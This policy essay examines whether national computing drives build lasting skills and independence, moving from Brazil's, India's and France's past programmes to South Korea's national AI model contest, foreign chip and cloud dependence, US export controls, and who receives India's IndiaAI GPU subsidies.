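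Luzio and Greenstein report that many people lost their jobs after 1990, and that some engineers moved into sales at joint ventures with foreign companies. Since the industry cut research spending by two-thirds between 1989 and 1992, most of its design jobs probably disappeared. Engineers who sell foreign machines can still advise customers, but their design skills soon become outdated.

The best evidence on what survived comes from Ribeiro, Prochnik and DeNegri's *Crescimento e produtividade da indústria de informática brasileira* (2010), which uses interviews with eight leading firms and industry-wide data from 1996 to 2005. One interviewee recalled that in the early 1990s, "Companies stopped producing and focused on buying and selling." Manufacturing later recovered. About 5,000 people made computers and peripherals in 1990 and more than 25,000 did so in 2005, although these figures come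 from different sources. The 1990 figure must also use a narrower definition, because it is very low compared with the 34,600 people Brazilian computer firms employed in 1986.

Brazilian firms did best with products that had to suit local conditions, such as receipt printers that complied with Brazil's complicated tax rules, attendance clocks that complied with its labour laws, and equipment for shops and banks. They bought complex parts from Taiwan and China and put most of their own development effort into software. This work resembled the bank automation that Brazilian firms had excelled at under the reserve, so some of the expertise may have carried over.

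It is hard to show that the technical expertise survived. Positivo and Bematech, two of the most successful firms of the 2000s, started only around 1990. Ribeiro and his co-authors found that the entry and exit of firms accounted for 67 to 75% of productivity growth between 1997 and 2005, depending on the measure. The new firms may have hired people who had trained under the reserve, but the study did not follow individuals. The interviewed firms did not regard universities as a useful source of technology, even though a tax law pushed companies to fund joint research with them. But almost all the firms could find enough skilled workers, so the universities may have helped more through their graduates than through their inventions.

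Protection led to at least one lasting invention, the programming language Lua. A group at the Catholic University in Rio de Janeiro created it in 1993 for Petrobras, the state oil company. Its creators have explained that trade barriers made foreign software hard to obtain, so their group was used to writing its own tools. Programmers around the world now use Lua, especially in video games. But we can learn little from one success about the many other Brazilians who had to do without the software they needed.

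### India: IBM's engineers and a state repair company

When IBM left India in 1978, the government gave a new state-owned company, the Computer Maintenance Corporation (CMC), the job of maintaining about 1,000 systems and other pieces of equipment at 520 customers. Ashok Parthasarathi, who had been Indira Gandhi's science adviser and attended CMC's board meetings, writes in Frontline that CMC hired managers and engineers from IBM and ICL and bought IBM's stock of spare parts. By early 1980 CMC was maintaining both IBM's old machines and ECIL's. India thus kept these maintenance skills after IBM left, but foreign companies had taught many of them.

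CMC then moved from repair into designing whole systems. India was short of dollars but could pay the Soviet Union in rupees, so CMC bought Soviet copies of IBM processors and connected them to better Western printers and disk drives. Customers were using about 65 of these systems by the end of 1982. A team of 40 people from CMC and Indian Railways also developed a seat-reservation system. Parthasarathi dates its first use to 1983, though other sources more often say the mid-1980s. He was too closely involved to judge its quality neutrally. He also reports that about 100 of the first 200 engineers at the railways' own computing centre came from CMC and ECIL. This is one of the few cases where we can see trained people moving from a sovereignty programme to other useful work.

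ECIL's planned core of 300 specialists was small, and many of the roughly 1,000 people in its computer division by 1980 would have been factory and office staff. ECIL engineers applied some of the company's design skill to an electronic voting machine in the early 1980s, and the company still makes voting machines. Private firms also did some design. In *State policy, liberalisation and the development of the Indian software industry*, Heeks (1991) divides hardware producers into assemblers, design innovators and collaborators. He concludes that the software industry needed state intervention to grow but had become too focused on exports.

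Most Indians who learned computing learned to use computers rather than build them. Engineering students at Kanpur had been learning to use them since 1963, and in the early 1980s universities began to offer a master's degree in computer applications to graduates of other subjects. Students on these courses needed access to a computer, but not necessarily an Indian one.

Many of the best-trained graduates left India. Sukhatme and Mahadevan traced people who graduated from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay between 1973 and 1977 and found that about 31% had settled abroad. Their survey covered all branches of engineering, so the rate for computing may have differed. Some emigrants later helped Indian software firms find American customers, but they were little help to a manufacturer like ECIL, which needed designers at the time.

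### France: the institute that outlived the champion

France's Plan Calcul probably left its most durable expertise in IRIA, the public research institute founded alongside the computer maker CII. In the early 1970s, an IRIA team under Louis Pouzin began building Cyclades, a network connecting computers at French universities and research centres. It used CII minicomputers to route traffic.

Telephone engineers wanted a data network to set up a connection between two computers, keep track of it, and deliver everything in the right order. Pouzin's team designed a network that sent each small packet of data separately, by whatever route was available, and left the computers at either end to put the packets in order and request any missing ones. The network could therefore be cheap and simple, and an exchange could continue after a link broke. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn drew on this idea when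 they designed the basic rules of the internet, and Gérard Le Lann, who had worked on Cyclades, spent a year with Cerf's group at Stanford.

The Cyclades network outlasted CII and ran until 1981. The French telecommunications authority favoured its own network, whose design telephone engineers preferred, and the government stopped funding Cyclades. IRIA survived under the name Inria and remains France's national centre for computer science. It had also helped pay for the research in Marseille that produced Prolog, a logic programming language that influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project.

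Government funding had a large intellectual effect for relatively little money, but France hardly benefited from it commercially. France also did not need a national champion to get these results. Cyclades used CII's minicomputers, but the team could have built a similar network with American ones. The Plan Calcul may have mattered more politically, by persuading ministers to fund an institute that they might otherwise have founded later or made smaller.

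### Were skills the lasting return?

The earlier drives clearly trained people, but it is harder to tell what those people would have learned without protection. Countries could also gain expertise from foreign companies without closing their markets. IBM and ICL trained many of the engineers who later worked for CMC, IBM offered India a research centre, and Taiwan began its chip industry by sending engineers to train at RCA.

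Protection gave Brazil's computer engineers somewhere to practise design. Without Cobra and its rivals, many of them would probably have gone into sales, moved to other industries or emigrated. The market reserve delayed this for about fifteen years and gave some of them experience they could not have got from a degree. But such experience loses value quickly in computing, so a policy wastes much of the expertise it paid for if most of the design jobs disappear when it ends.

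The reserve was also an expensive way to train people. Luzio and Greenstein estimated in 1993 that Brazil's microcomputer buyers lost $716 million between 1984 and 1988. Even if the reserve supported 5,000 researchers, that is about $143,000 each, enough for several years of study abroad. In some ways this overstates the cost of training, since the researchers also developed products and some of the buyers' losses became income for Brazilian companies. But it leaves out what people failed to learn because they could not afford a computer.

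Most of the evidence that skills survived is anecdotal. A proper test would compare the careers of engineers at protected firms with those of similar graduates who worked elsewhere. Otherwise we cannot tell whether Cobra improved its engineers' skills or hired people who were already skilled. None of the studies discussed so far makes this comparison, and the people who could supply the information are not always eager to help. Since 2010, Cukierman has repeatedly asked an email list of former Cobra engineers to contribute to a conference on the history of computing, with few results.

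The old drives also produced skilled people, but it is doubtful that this justified the cost of protection. The case for the training is strongest at Inria and CMC, which didn't force anyone to buy an inferior computer.

### What does training a model teach?

For most countries today, the nearest equivalent to designing a computer is training a large model from scratch. South Korea is trying this on an unusual scale. In June 2025 it launched a contest to build a national AI model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Five teams entered the first stage, and the government has eliminated some of them after each evaluation.

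SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) details what one team had to learn in about four months. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, but only 33 billion are active at a time. Most of its layers contain 192 small networks called experts, and the model sends each piece of text to eight of them, plus one that processes every piece.

The company planned to train the model for 75 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, assuming each would perform 384 trillion calculations per second. In the first configuration tested, each performed only 95 trillion. The engineers had spread the model's expert subnetworks across groups of 32 GPUs, which had to exchange data constantly over a network that could not keep up. They reduced the groups to eight GPUs and divided the model's layers into 16 consecutive stages instead of eight. Then they switched much of the arithmetic to less precise 8-bit numbers and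 combined some steps. The last column of this table applies the measured speeds to the original plan.

| Configuration | Trillion calculations per second per GPU | Days needed on 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 384 | 75 |
| First configuration | 95 | 302 |
| Smaller expert groups, more stages | 261 | 110 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 289 | 100 |
| Combined steps | 302 | 95 |

Even the best of these speeds was lower than planned. A few days into training, SK Telecom increased the number of GPUs to 1,536 and finished the run in about 73 days. Other teams had already published the main techniques, but engineers have to try them to find out which ones work on their own equipment.

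The company's second model is better evidence that the team learned something lasting. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, planned around 70 days of training on 512 newer GPUs. The team reused the first model's system for preparing data and replaced its method of keeping training stable with a simpler one. A.X K2 was trained on less text than A.X K1 but scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some tests. Part of the improvement came from outside the company, through newer public datasets and stronger open models that generated training text. Both models also follow published designs by the Chinese company DeepSeek in important respects, so only part of the design was the team's own.

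Training a model from scratch directly teaches only a small number of people. The A.X K1 report lists 60 contributors, 25 of them core, and marks ten as having since changed affiliation. If those ten moved to other Korean companies or universities, they may have spread what they learned, but if they went abroad, South Korea may have lost their expertise.

### What counts as "from scratch"?

In January 2026 South Korea's science ministry eliminated a team led by Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, for relying on another company's parameters. Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* explains that Naver had used a vision encoder from Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The encoder turns images and video into numbers that the rest of the model can process. Naver's model passed the performance test but failed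 the independence test. According to Asia Business Daily, Naver replied that it had its own encoder.

The ministry allowed open-source tools and designs. But it required teams to reset all the parameters and retrain them on data they had secured themselves, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that legal rights matter more, and that a country has enough control if it may modify and run the model on its own. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University thought the ministry was right to avoid technological dependence in a model meant for critical national infrastructure.

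The disagreement arises partly because the contest has two goals. Kyung-jeon Lee has the better argument if South Korea mainly wants control, because Alibaba cannot easily take back an encoder that Naver has already downloaded under an open licence. The ministry's rule makes more sense if the country wants engineers who know how to train every part of a model, although a team that rebuilds a freely available component has less time for harder problems. Brazil's one-licence rule for minicomputers involved a similar trade-off.

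The second evaluation gave less weight to technical achievement than one might expect. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif, a start-up that had joined after the first round, scored 47 on an international index of model performance, ahead of SK Telecom's 35. The ministry still eliminated Motif in August 2026 because experts and users rated its model lower for usability and practical application. Eliminating Motif is reasonable if the aim is to get Korean companies to use Korean models, but it ended contest support for the team with the best benchmark results.

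Elimination does not have to break up a team. The Korea Times (2026) reported that by September 2026 the government had chosen a Naver-led group to build a cybersecurity model and planned to lend it up to 256 GPUs. It is less certain that the remaining teams will continue. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that South Korea plans a separate 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) programme in 2027 to compete with leading Chinese open models, and that the older contest will shift towards industrial uses. SK Telecom's experience suggests that engineers learn a great deal from a second attempt, so employing some of the same people in the new programme would help.

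### What do countries learn by adapting open models?

Most countries with sovereign model projects adapt an open-weight model by continuing its training on a smaller collection of text, which is easier than training a model from scratch. CNAS counted 21 projects that train models from scratch as of June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Of the 25 projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 use Llama models from the American company Meta.

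People who adapt a model learn to collect and clean data, test the model's answers and run it reliably for users. They do not learn to select trillions of words of training text or keep more than a thousand GPUs working together for months. Their work is closest to CMC's when it combined Soviet processors with Western disk drives, because they can build a useful system but cannot make its central part.

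Training from scratch also costs far more per person than adapting an existing model. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) reports an official's estimate that renting GPUs for six months would cost about 40 billion won for each remaining Korean team. That is about $30 million, or $500,000 per member for a team of 60. The cost per person may be lower because each team includes staff from several organisations, and the country also gets a model for its money. Adapting an existing model takes a small fraction of that computing power, so the same budget could train many more people, though they would not learn how to rescue a large training run that is going wrong.

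## Does public compute reduce dependence on foreign suppliers?

SK Telecom's engineers trained A.X K1 from scratch, but on American chips. CNAS's index of sovereign AI projects lists eleven partners for the model, all of them Korean, and Nvidia appears only in the technical details. A country can put its own companies, universities and ministries in charge of a project and still rely on a foreign supplier for the part it would find hardest to replace.

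### Who supplies the projects, and who pays for them?

More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects in the CNAS index have a disclosed foreign partner, and about half have a disclosed American one. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects, and other American companies sell many of them servers, cloud platforms and networking equipment.

These shares are probably too low, because CNAS can count only what governments and companies disclose. For instance, Spain's 1HealthAI, a planned $97 million computing centre for health research in Galicia, lists only Spanish and EU partners and has not specified its accelerators, though it will almost certainly have to buy foreign ones.

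The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since CNAS first published the index in April 2026. About half of the projects added since January disclose none. More countries may be finding capable companies at home, but it may also be that some new projects haven't chosen their suppliers yet and that others run on Nvidia chips without listing Nvidia as a partner, as A.X K1 did. The number of projects that rely on a foreign partner is still growing, because the other half of the new projects disclose one.

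Disclosed spending is concentrated in fewer countries than the projects are. Ten countries account for about 90% of it, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Disclosed totals in the other 57 countries in the index rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars.

But disclosed spending doesn't tell us how much governments have spent. CNAS adds together statements of intent, signed contracts, approved budgets and past spending, because its sources often don't distinguish between them. If one government announces a $10 billion plan and another has already spent $500 million on a working cluster, the first looks twenty times bigger even if it hasn't bought any chips. Plans also fall through. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University survey (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), reports that OpenAI has shelved its Stargate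 UK data-centre project. If we could count only money spent, the UAE and Japan might have a smaller lead, or none.

### Where the data centres are, who owns them and whose chips they use

The census by Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford shows how the answer changes with the level of control. They checked the customer websites of nine cloud providers, three each from the US, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market. All nine run "public clouds", meaning that anyone can rent the service, not that a government pays for it.

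At the end of 2024 the nine companies had 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. ITPro reports that 132 of these regions, in 33 countries, offered accelerators, though other press reports put the number of countries at 32. I will call these 132 regions AI hubs. In 24 of the countries, customers could rent chips suitable for training models, while the other nine countries had only chips suited to running them. The only hubs in South America were in Brazil, and the only ones in Africa were in South Africa.

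| | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the 132 hubs | 20% | 17% | 64% |
| Nationality of the cloud company | 66% | 30% | 5% |
| Nationality of the chip supplier | About 95% | At most 5% | At most 5% |

AI computing hubs are more widely spread by location than by the nationality of the companies that run them. Of the hubs, 84 are outside the US and China, but American and Chinese companies run at least 78 of those. A New York Times report, reprinted in the NZ Herald, lists 87 hubs run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European companies, so at most six of the 84 are European-run.

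*Just 32 countries have an AI data center* (Keegan, 2025) reports that American companies supply 95.5% of AI accelerators. This equals 126 out of 132, so the figure probably refers to hubs rather than individual chips. Only the US and China host accelerators from their own suppliers. Chinese cloud companies had 19 hubs abroad, and all but three used Nvidia chips. A government that rented from Alibaba to avoid an American cloud company might therefore still have relied on American hardware.

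A data centre's location does have practical value. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, has no computing power nearby, so it rents it from other continents. Its staff do most of their work in the morning because data moves faster while American programmers are asleep. A local data centre would help Qhala no matter who owned it.

The main weakness of the census is that it counts a hub with a few hundred chips the same as one with tens of thousands. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, describes an earlier census and interviews with ten experts, none of whom could or would say how many GPUs each hub had. The experts generally agreed that American hubs were likely to have more. Richardson and colleagues cite a Synergy Research Group estimate that the US has 54% of computing power, much more than its 20% share of hubs. The Organisation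 for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) now continues the census with automated queries to cloud providers, but according to its *AI compute* page, the data still show only which chips are available, not how many.

The census leaves out small local providers, state supercomputers and companies' private clusters, so it misses much of the public compute that governments have paid for. Richardson and colleagues cover more of it. They collected 775 public and private data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the US, worth $360 billion including planned investment, and recorded who operated each one. They found the projects by asking Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, and then checked its sources by hand.

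American companies operated 18% of these projects by number but 48% by value. Among projects described as having AI uses, they operated 56% by value, while companies from the host country operated 19%. No operator could be identified for projects worth 36% of the total value, so the American share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the projects in the CNAS index began.

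### How dependence moves from one layer to another

Suppose a health ministry keeps its records on an American company's cloud and worries that the US government could demand the data or that the company could suspend the service. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) cites a real suspension, in which Microsoft ended an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service in 2025. Suppose the ministry responds by building its own data centre with 5,000 Nvidia GPUs and paying the national phone company to run it.

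The cloud company can no longer cut off the ministry, but the ministry now needs Nvidia, or someone who sells Nvidia's products, for replacement parts and the next generation of chips. Its programmers write software for those chips, and moving to a rival such as AMD or Intel could require them to rewrite much of it. Nvidia's NeMo tools for building models are open source, but using them in a working service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year, or $22.5 million a year for 5,000 GPUs. The US government can also stop Nvidia from selling the ministry more chips.

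CNAS rightly concludes that national data centres only shift a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another, but the shift can still be worthwhile. A cloud company can suspend a customer overnight, whereas chips already installed keep running if their maker stops selling to the country. The government would then have time to look for another supplier, as India did when it kept IBM's old computers working for years after the company left. It would have less time than India did if its work depended on keeping up with frontier AI, because better chips come out so often.

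### What do companies sell as sovereignty?

Nvidia has done more than any other company to spread the idea of sovereign AI. It began promoting the term in late 2023, and Meinhardt and her co-authors found that by June 2026 it had led or supported "AI factories" in 25 countries. These are data centres that Nvidia designs as a complete package of chips, networking and software, and some take as little as 90 days to install. Its partner is often a phone company, such as Ooredoo in Qatar or Telconet in Ecuador. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. It also gives Nvidia customers besides the large American cloud companies, which are developing their own chips.

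Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell "sovereign" clouds, which the Stanford survey divides into three types.

| Type of cloud | Who operates it | What the customer gains | What the customer still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud with extra controls | The American company | Local storage and, in some cases, its own encryption keys | A company subject to US law |
| Partner-operated cloud | Usually a local company using American technology | More legal protection from US demands for data | American software and updates |
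| Disconnected cloud | Security-cleared local staff | A service that can keep running if outside links fail | American technology, including any later upgrades |

With the first type, a customer that holds the encryption keys can make its stored data unreadable to the cloud company, but the company could still suspend the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and her co-authors reasonably take such promises as an admission that American law still applies to these clouds.

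The second type changes who is legally responsible. In France, the defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs a cloud built on Google's technology, and other French companies own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Only staff who live in the EU operate Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so it gives less protection from American legal demands than a French-owned cloud would.

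Armed forces and intelligence agencies mostly use the third type, but the Stanford survey raises questions about how disconnected some of these systems are and whether European defence agencies could still be vulnerable to a remote shutdown.

Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI offers countries local access to its models but not ownership of them. The programme had 18 initiatives under way in June 2026. About half involved Stargate, the company's data-centre project, and six were only about education. A government can adapt OpenAI's models to its language and services, but it can't inspect or modify the underlying system. It would have more control over an open-weight model running on chips it owned, although that model might be less capable.

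These products have benefits: Meinhardt and her co-authors find that they have given many local developers their first access to GPUs, and that most of the products can keep important data inside the country. A small government may also get chips more easily through a large cloud company that already bargains with Nvidia. But the government should be clear about which risk it is paying to reduce. For example, local storage does little to help a ministry worried about export controls, and a ministry worried about foreign courts needs a different operator.

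### Is compute like oil?

Yew and her co-authors compare sovereign AI with the Middle East's struggle for control of its oil in the 20th century. Foreign companies ran the oil industry under agreements that gave them exclusive rights to large areas of land. The Iraq Petroleum Company had an Iraqi name, but foreign companies controlled it and took the profits. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company calculated the government's royalties with complicated formulas, which helped turn political disputes about who should control the oil into technical ones about accounting.

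Several governments nationalised their oil but remained dependent on foreign expertise. Oil companies had mostly trained local workers to operate particular suppliers' machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. Yew and her co-authors see a similar risk when Nvidia trains people to use its own products, as it has done with more than 100,000 developers in India. They suggest that governments measure how much technology each company transfers. Saudi Arabia's oil company, Aramco, did something like this after nationalisation, when it began scoring suppliers on local training, research and wages. A score for AI could give more credit for skills that work on any company's chips than for skills tied to one product.

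The comparison with oil is convincing about skills, since the old computing drives also taught many more people to use machines than to design them. It is less convincing about bargaining power. Oil companies needed access to a particular country's oil, so its government could threaten to take over the fields. Nvidia can sell its chips almost anywhere, and a government that seized a foreign-owned data centre would get chips that soon became outdated and might be unable to buy replacements. Yew et al. acknowledge part of this difference, noting that oil companies came to buy a resource while AI companies present themselves as supplying one.

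Oxford researcher Vili Lehdonvirta told the New York Times that countries with compute could gain the kind of influence that oil producers have had. By that comparison, most middle powers seem closer to oil importers than to producers.

Importers can still have leverage. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that a country might deter suppliers from cutting it off if it has critical minerals, cheap energy, valuable data or a market too large to lose. But this leverage may work only once, because suppliers would then look for alternatives. Japan had leverage over IBM because its market was promising, but few middle powers today have a market that Nvidia could not afford to lose.

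### What can the US government do with this position?

The US government has already used its power over chip exports in bargaining. During the Biden administration, an Emirati company promised to keep out Chinese technology in return for access to technology from Nvidia and Microsoft. American export controls caused long delays to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Friendly relations don't guarantee access. Kenya's president attended a state dinner at the White House in 2024, but several months later the US left Kenya off a list of countries with open access to the chips.

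The rules also change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed sorting countries into tiers with different access to AI chips. This rule is now defunct, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. In January 2026 the Trump administration made it easier to get a licence to sell China certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026) explains that an independent laboratory in the US must test these chips before export. By default, the US still refuses licences to send the same chips to China from a third country.

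The US also imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that pass through the country on their way to customers elsewhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Chips for China have to enter the US for testing, but a middle power could presumably avoid the tariff by having its chips shipped directly from a factory in Asia.

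On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even when they operate outside China. Quartz (2026) reports that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been getting such chips through their operations in countries like Malaysia. The guidance means that a host country can't decide alone which companies on its territory may buy the best chips. Malaysia might welcome a Chinese-owned data centre, but the US can still refuse to let Nvidia supply it.

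The US is also organising friendly countries into Pax Silica, a group formed in December 2025 that covers the AI supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and models. It announced plans to expand the group in June 2026 (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). In November, the US, India and eight other countries signed a declaration in San Francisco that treats protecting these supply chains as a joint task (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*).

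So far, the declaration looks more like a framework for cooperation than a guarantee of chips. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that it provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Members may eventually get more reliable supplies, and those with minerals or factories may gain some influence over the US in return. But they may also come under pressure to avoid Chinese technology, as the Emirati company did.

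### Are Chinese chips an alternative?

China's Huawei makes AI chips called Ascend, and African policymakers have discussed using Chinese chips in existing data centres. Lacina Koné, who runs the digital policy group Smart Africa, told the New York Times that Africa would make a deal with anyone who could provide GPUs. Experts consider Huawei's chips less advanced than Nvidia's, but a hospital or university running only a modest open-weight model may not need the best chips.

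Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* finds that Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips, notably Ascend, alongside others. Nvidia still dominates among developers that disclose their training hardware, including Chinese ones, but more than 40% of all developers give no public indication of what they used.

A country that replaced Nvidia's chips with Huawei's would depend on China instead of the US. It would gain more from being able to use both, since neither government could then cut it off completely. Brookings (2026) recommends this kind of diversification, along with technical standards that make it easier to move software between suppliers. However, engineers would have to maintain software for two kinds of chip, and the US might refuse to supply a country that buys from Huawei, which would force it to choose between them.

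### Which countries' shares have moved?

The share of AI hubs in the US and China seems to have fallen. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and his co-authors found 101 cloud regions with GPUs, 49% of them in those two countries. By the end of 2024 the share was 36%. Part of the fall may come from changes in method, because the later census added three European companies and found 22 hubs in China, down from 27. But even without the six European-run hubs, the share would be about 38%.

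The most powerful chips were slower to spread. In the 2023 census, nine regions offered Nvidia's H100, then its best chip for training AI. Eight were in the US and one was in the Netherlands.

It is harder to tell whether ownership has spread, because the first census covered only American and Chinese cloud companies. The rise in projects with no disclosed foreign partner is encouraging for countries that want more control. European ownership may also grow. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI sovereignty are you buying* describes an EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, that aims to keep non-European companies from running clouds for sensitive work. Like Brazil's market reserve, the law restricts companies based on who owns them, but it covers a much smaller part of the market and would not give Europe its own supply of chips.

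There is no comparable sign that middle powers have gained share in the chip market. Any sales Huawei takes from Nvidia would reduce the American share but not the combined share of the US and China.

Middle powers would also have to expand their computing capacity much faster than the leaders to increase their share of the world's total. If the US and China had 900 of the world's 1,000 units of compute and doubled their capacity to 1,800, the other countries would have to more than triple theirs, from 100 units to about 318, to raise their share from 10% to 15%. In 2025 alone, five American companies pledged to spend more than $300 billion, much of it on AI infrastructure. That is nearly as much as the $360 billion that Richardson and his co-authors counted for all 775 projects outside the US, some of them only planned.

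## Who gets to use public compute inside a country?

Most middle powers can do little about their share of the world's computing power, but they can decide who at home uses the GPUs they pay for. India is a good place to study because its compute portal lists approved users, with the number of GPUs and the subsidy each one receives. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a paper from the government's press office, presents the subsidy scheme as a way to open up AI development, which a lack of computing power had restricted to a few large institutions. By October 2026, however, sixteen awards for building large models accounted for 83% of the subsidy.

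### How the IndiaAI scheme works

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years. The government buys few chips itself and instead invites private companies to bid for the right to offer each type of GPU. The lowest bid sets the price on the mission's portal. The companies own the GPUs and run them in their own data centres. The state pays part of the rent for approved users, who pay the rest directly to the supplier.

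The government originally wanted 10,000 GPUs, but by mid-2025 companies such as Yotta and Sify had offered 34,333, according to NeGD (2025), the electronics ministry's e-governance division. IANS (2026), a news agency, put the total at 38,231 in March 2026. Nearly all the chips come from American companies.

The Indian government advertises a price of ₹65 (about 75 cents) per GPU-hour, but few people training a model would pay so little. According to a ministerial answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the average winning bid was ₹115 and the state would pay up to 40% of the cost, so a user with the full subsidy would pay ₹69. The best chips cost more than the average. The personal website veda.ng, which compiles official documents, lists Nvidia's H100 at ₹153 an hour on demand, or ₹134 an hour on a monthly rental. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner* (2026) lists AMD's MI325X at about ₹169.

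Renting eight H100s for a week, or 1,344 GPU-hours, would cost a university laboratory about ₹206,000 at full price and ₹123,000 after the maximum 40% subsidy. At the advertised rate, the laboratory would pay ₹87,000.

Even so, the scheme is cheap for users. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science found that international cloud companies charge $3.67 to $4.10 (more than ₹300) an hour for an A100. A subsidised H100, which is newer and faster, costs ₹92 an hour. Amazon's cloud business helped fund the centre's project, so the centre had no obvious reason to favour Amazon's Indian competitors.

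### Who can apply?

IndiaAI requires researchers to have an h-index of at least 5, at least 150 citations, or a paper in an AI-related journal with an impact factor above 2.5. An h-index of 5 means that a researcher has written five papers with at least five citations each. A young scientist with only two papers, each cited 80 times, has an h-index of 2 but qualifies with 160 citations. The journal test is of limited help because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which usually have no impact factor.

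Start-ups need official recognition, which is available to companies up to ten years old with turnover of no more than ₹1 billion. They also need experience in AI and either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding. Students, early-stage researchers and early-stage start-ups have their own categories with easier requirements. Government bodies need a letter from a senior official.

Applicants who pass these tests still need approval for each project. IndiaAI's FAQ for the portal says requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours get automatic approval. But the Centre for Society and Policy, which worked from the detailed user policy, says automatic approval is only for senior researchers and IndiaAI fellows who want no more than 50 GPUs and are willing to pay full price. Students and junior researchers need an endorsement from their institution, and start-ups need clearance from a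 government start-up centre. Anyone who wants a subsidy needs approval from a committee, however small the request.

The committee considers how clear the project is, whether it matters to the nation, what social good it might do and how experienced the team is. It then decides how much computing to allow and what share of the cost to pay. It accepts requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next. A researcher who finishes a proposal on 26 January would wait until February to submit it and until 10 March for an answer. Approved users lose their place if they don't start within 30 days.

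A company planning a long training run can tolerate a six-week wait, but the same wait is a serious obstacle for a student who wants to try an idea. With 5,000 GPU-hours, a laboratory could use eight GPUs for 26 days, which is enough to adapt a small open-weight model. SK Telecom's first national model took several hundred times as much. *Democratising Compute in India*, from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bangalore, argues that the subsidy has replaced a financial barrier with an administrative one. But part of the financial barrier remains, since a student without a grant may be unable to pay the 60% that the subsidy does not cover.

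### Who received the subsidy?

Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, is the scheme's best-known beneficiary. The government chose it from 67 applicants to build a large language model and assigned it 4,096 H100s for six months, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. That was about 12% of the 34,333 GPUs on offer. Outlook Business reported that suppliers had installed only about 17,374 of them, which would put Sarvam's share of the usable GPUs closer to a quarter.

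Sarvam's early share of the money was much larger. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* put Sarvam's subsidy at ₹987 million out of the ₹1.12 billion that the scheme had awarded by mid-2025, or 88%. The scheme has since grown more than tenfold, so the same award would now be less than 8% of the total.

The best recent figures come from the news site ThePrint, which analysed 304 approvals on the portal up to 8 October 2026. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report the results in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*. The table compares these results with the types of project that had approval in March, according to IANS. The paper omits ThePrint's figure for start-ups and small firms, so the table gives the remainder after subtracting the other groups.

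| Recipient | Share of 190 projects, March 2026 | Share of ₹12.75 billion subsidy, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Builders of foundation models | Not counted separately | 83% |
| Government bodies | 41% | 12.5% |
| Start-ups and small firms | 40% | About 4% |
| Researchers and students | 19% | 0.8% |

The sixteen awards to model builders averaged about ₹660 million, while the other 288 approvals averaged about ₹7.5 million. Some researchers received a subsidy of ₹18. At the maximum rate, that would pay the state's share of less than half an hour on an average GPU.

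Academics seem less likely than other registered users to get computing time. The Centre for Society and Policy counted 194 registered users in November 2025, and half were researchers, fellows, students or academic institutions. Four months later, the same groups had less than a fifth of the approved projects. Some may have registered without applying, and others may have applied and been rejected.

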